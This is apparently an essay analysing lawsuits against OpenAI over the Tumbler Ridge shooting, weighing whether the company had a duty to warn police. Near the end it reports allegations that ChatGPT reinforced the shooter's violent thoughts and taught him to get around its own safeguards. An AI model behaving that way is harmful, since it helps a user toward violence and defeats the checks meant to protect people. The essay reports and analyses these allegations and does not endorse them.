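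The plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI had a duty. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people threatened by their patients. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company had already argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. But according to the legal blog kylaleelawyer, no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes such a duty either.

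The moral case for a duty can be made without comparing ChatGPT to a therapist. OpenAI had chosen to look for violent users and had set a threshold for reporting them, much as the stranger on the pier in Robinson and Darley's study took on a rescue. OpenAI may also have been the only party outside the shooter's circle able to see the conversations. But it is doubtful that anyone else stopped watching because OpenAI was watching. The police already knew the shooter from earlier mental health contacts.

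Warning the police also has drawbacks that a pool alarm does not. Kwon said that OpenAI's teams have to protect users' privacy as well as identify signs of violence, and a lower threshold would presumably send officers to the homes of some harmless people. It is also uncertain whether a warning eight months earlier would have prevented the shooting. These are reasons to judge the decision less harshly than a monitor's failure to sound an alarm after detecting a drowning swimmer. They matter much less if, as the plaintiffs allege, trained reviewers had already concluded that the threat was credible.

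OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, though he could do so and still deny a legal duty to alert them. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, accused the company of a "documented failure to notify law enforcement", and the province sued in September.

The lawsuits accuse OpenAI of acts as well as omissions, including aiding and abetting the shooting. One complaint alleges that the company built GPT-4o to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). An American journalist reported in September that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026). The chat logs may help test these claims, and OpenAI has lost its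 attempt to keep the logs secret, according to Global News. If ChatGPT did help the shooter, public anger at OpenAI is a response to both an act and an omission, as it was with the Crumbleys.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Bond calls the first by a state, also combines an alleged omission with an alleged act. Filed in June 2026, it accuses the company of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and of marketing it as safe, including for children. The suit also concerns a different duty, a seller's duty to warn customers about its product, which does not imply a duty to warn the police about a customer.
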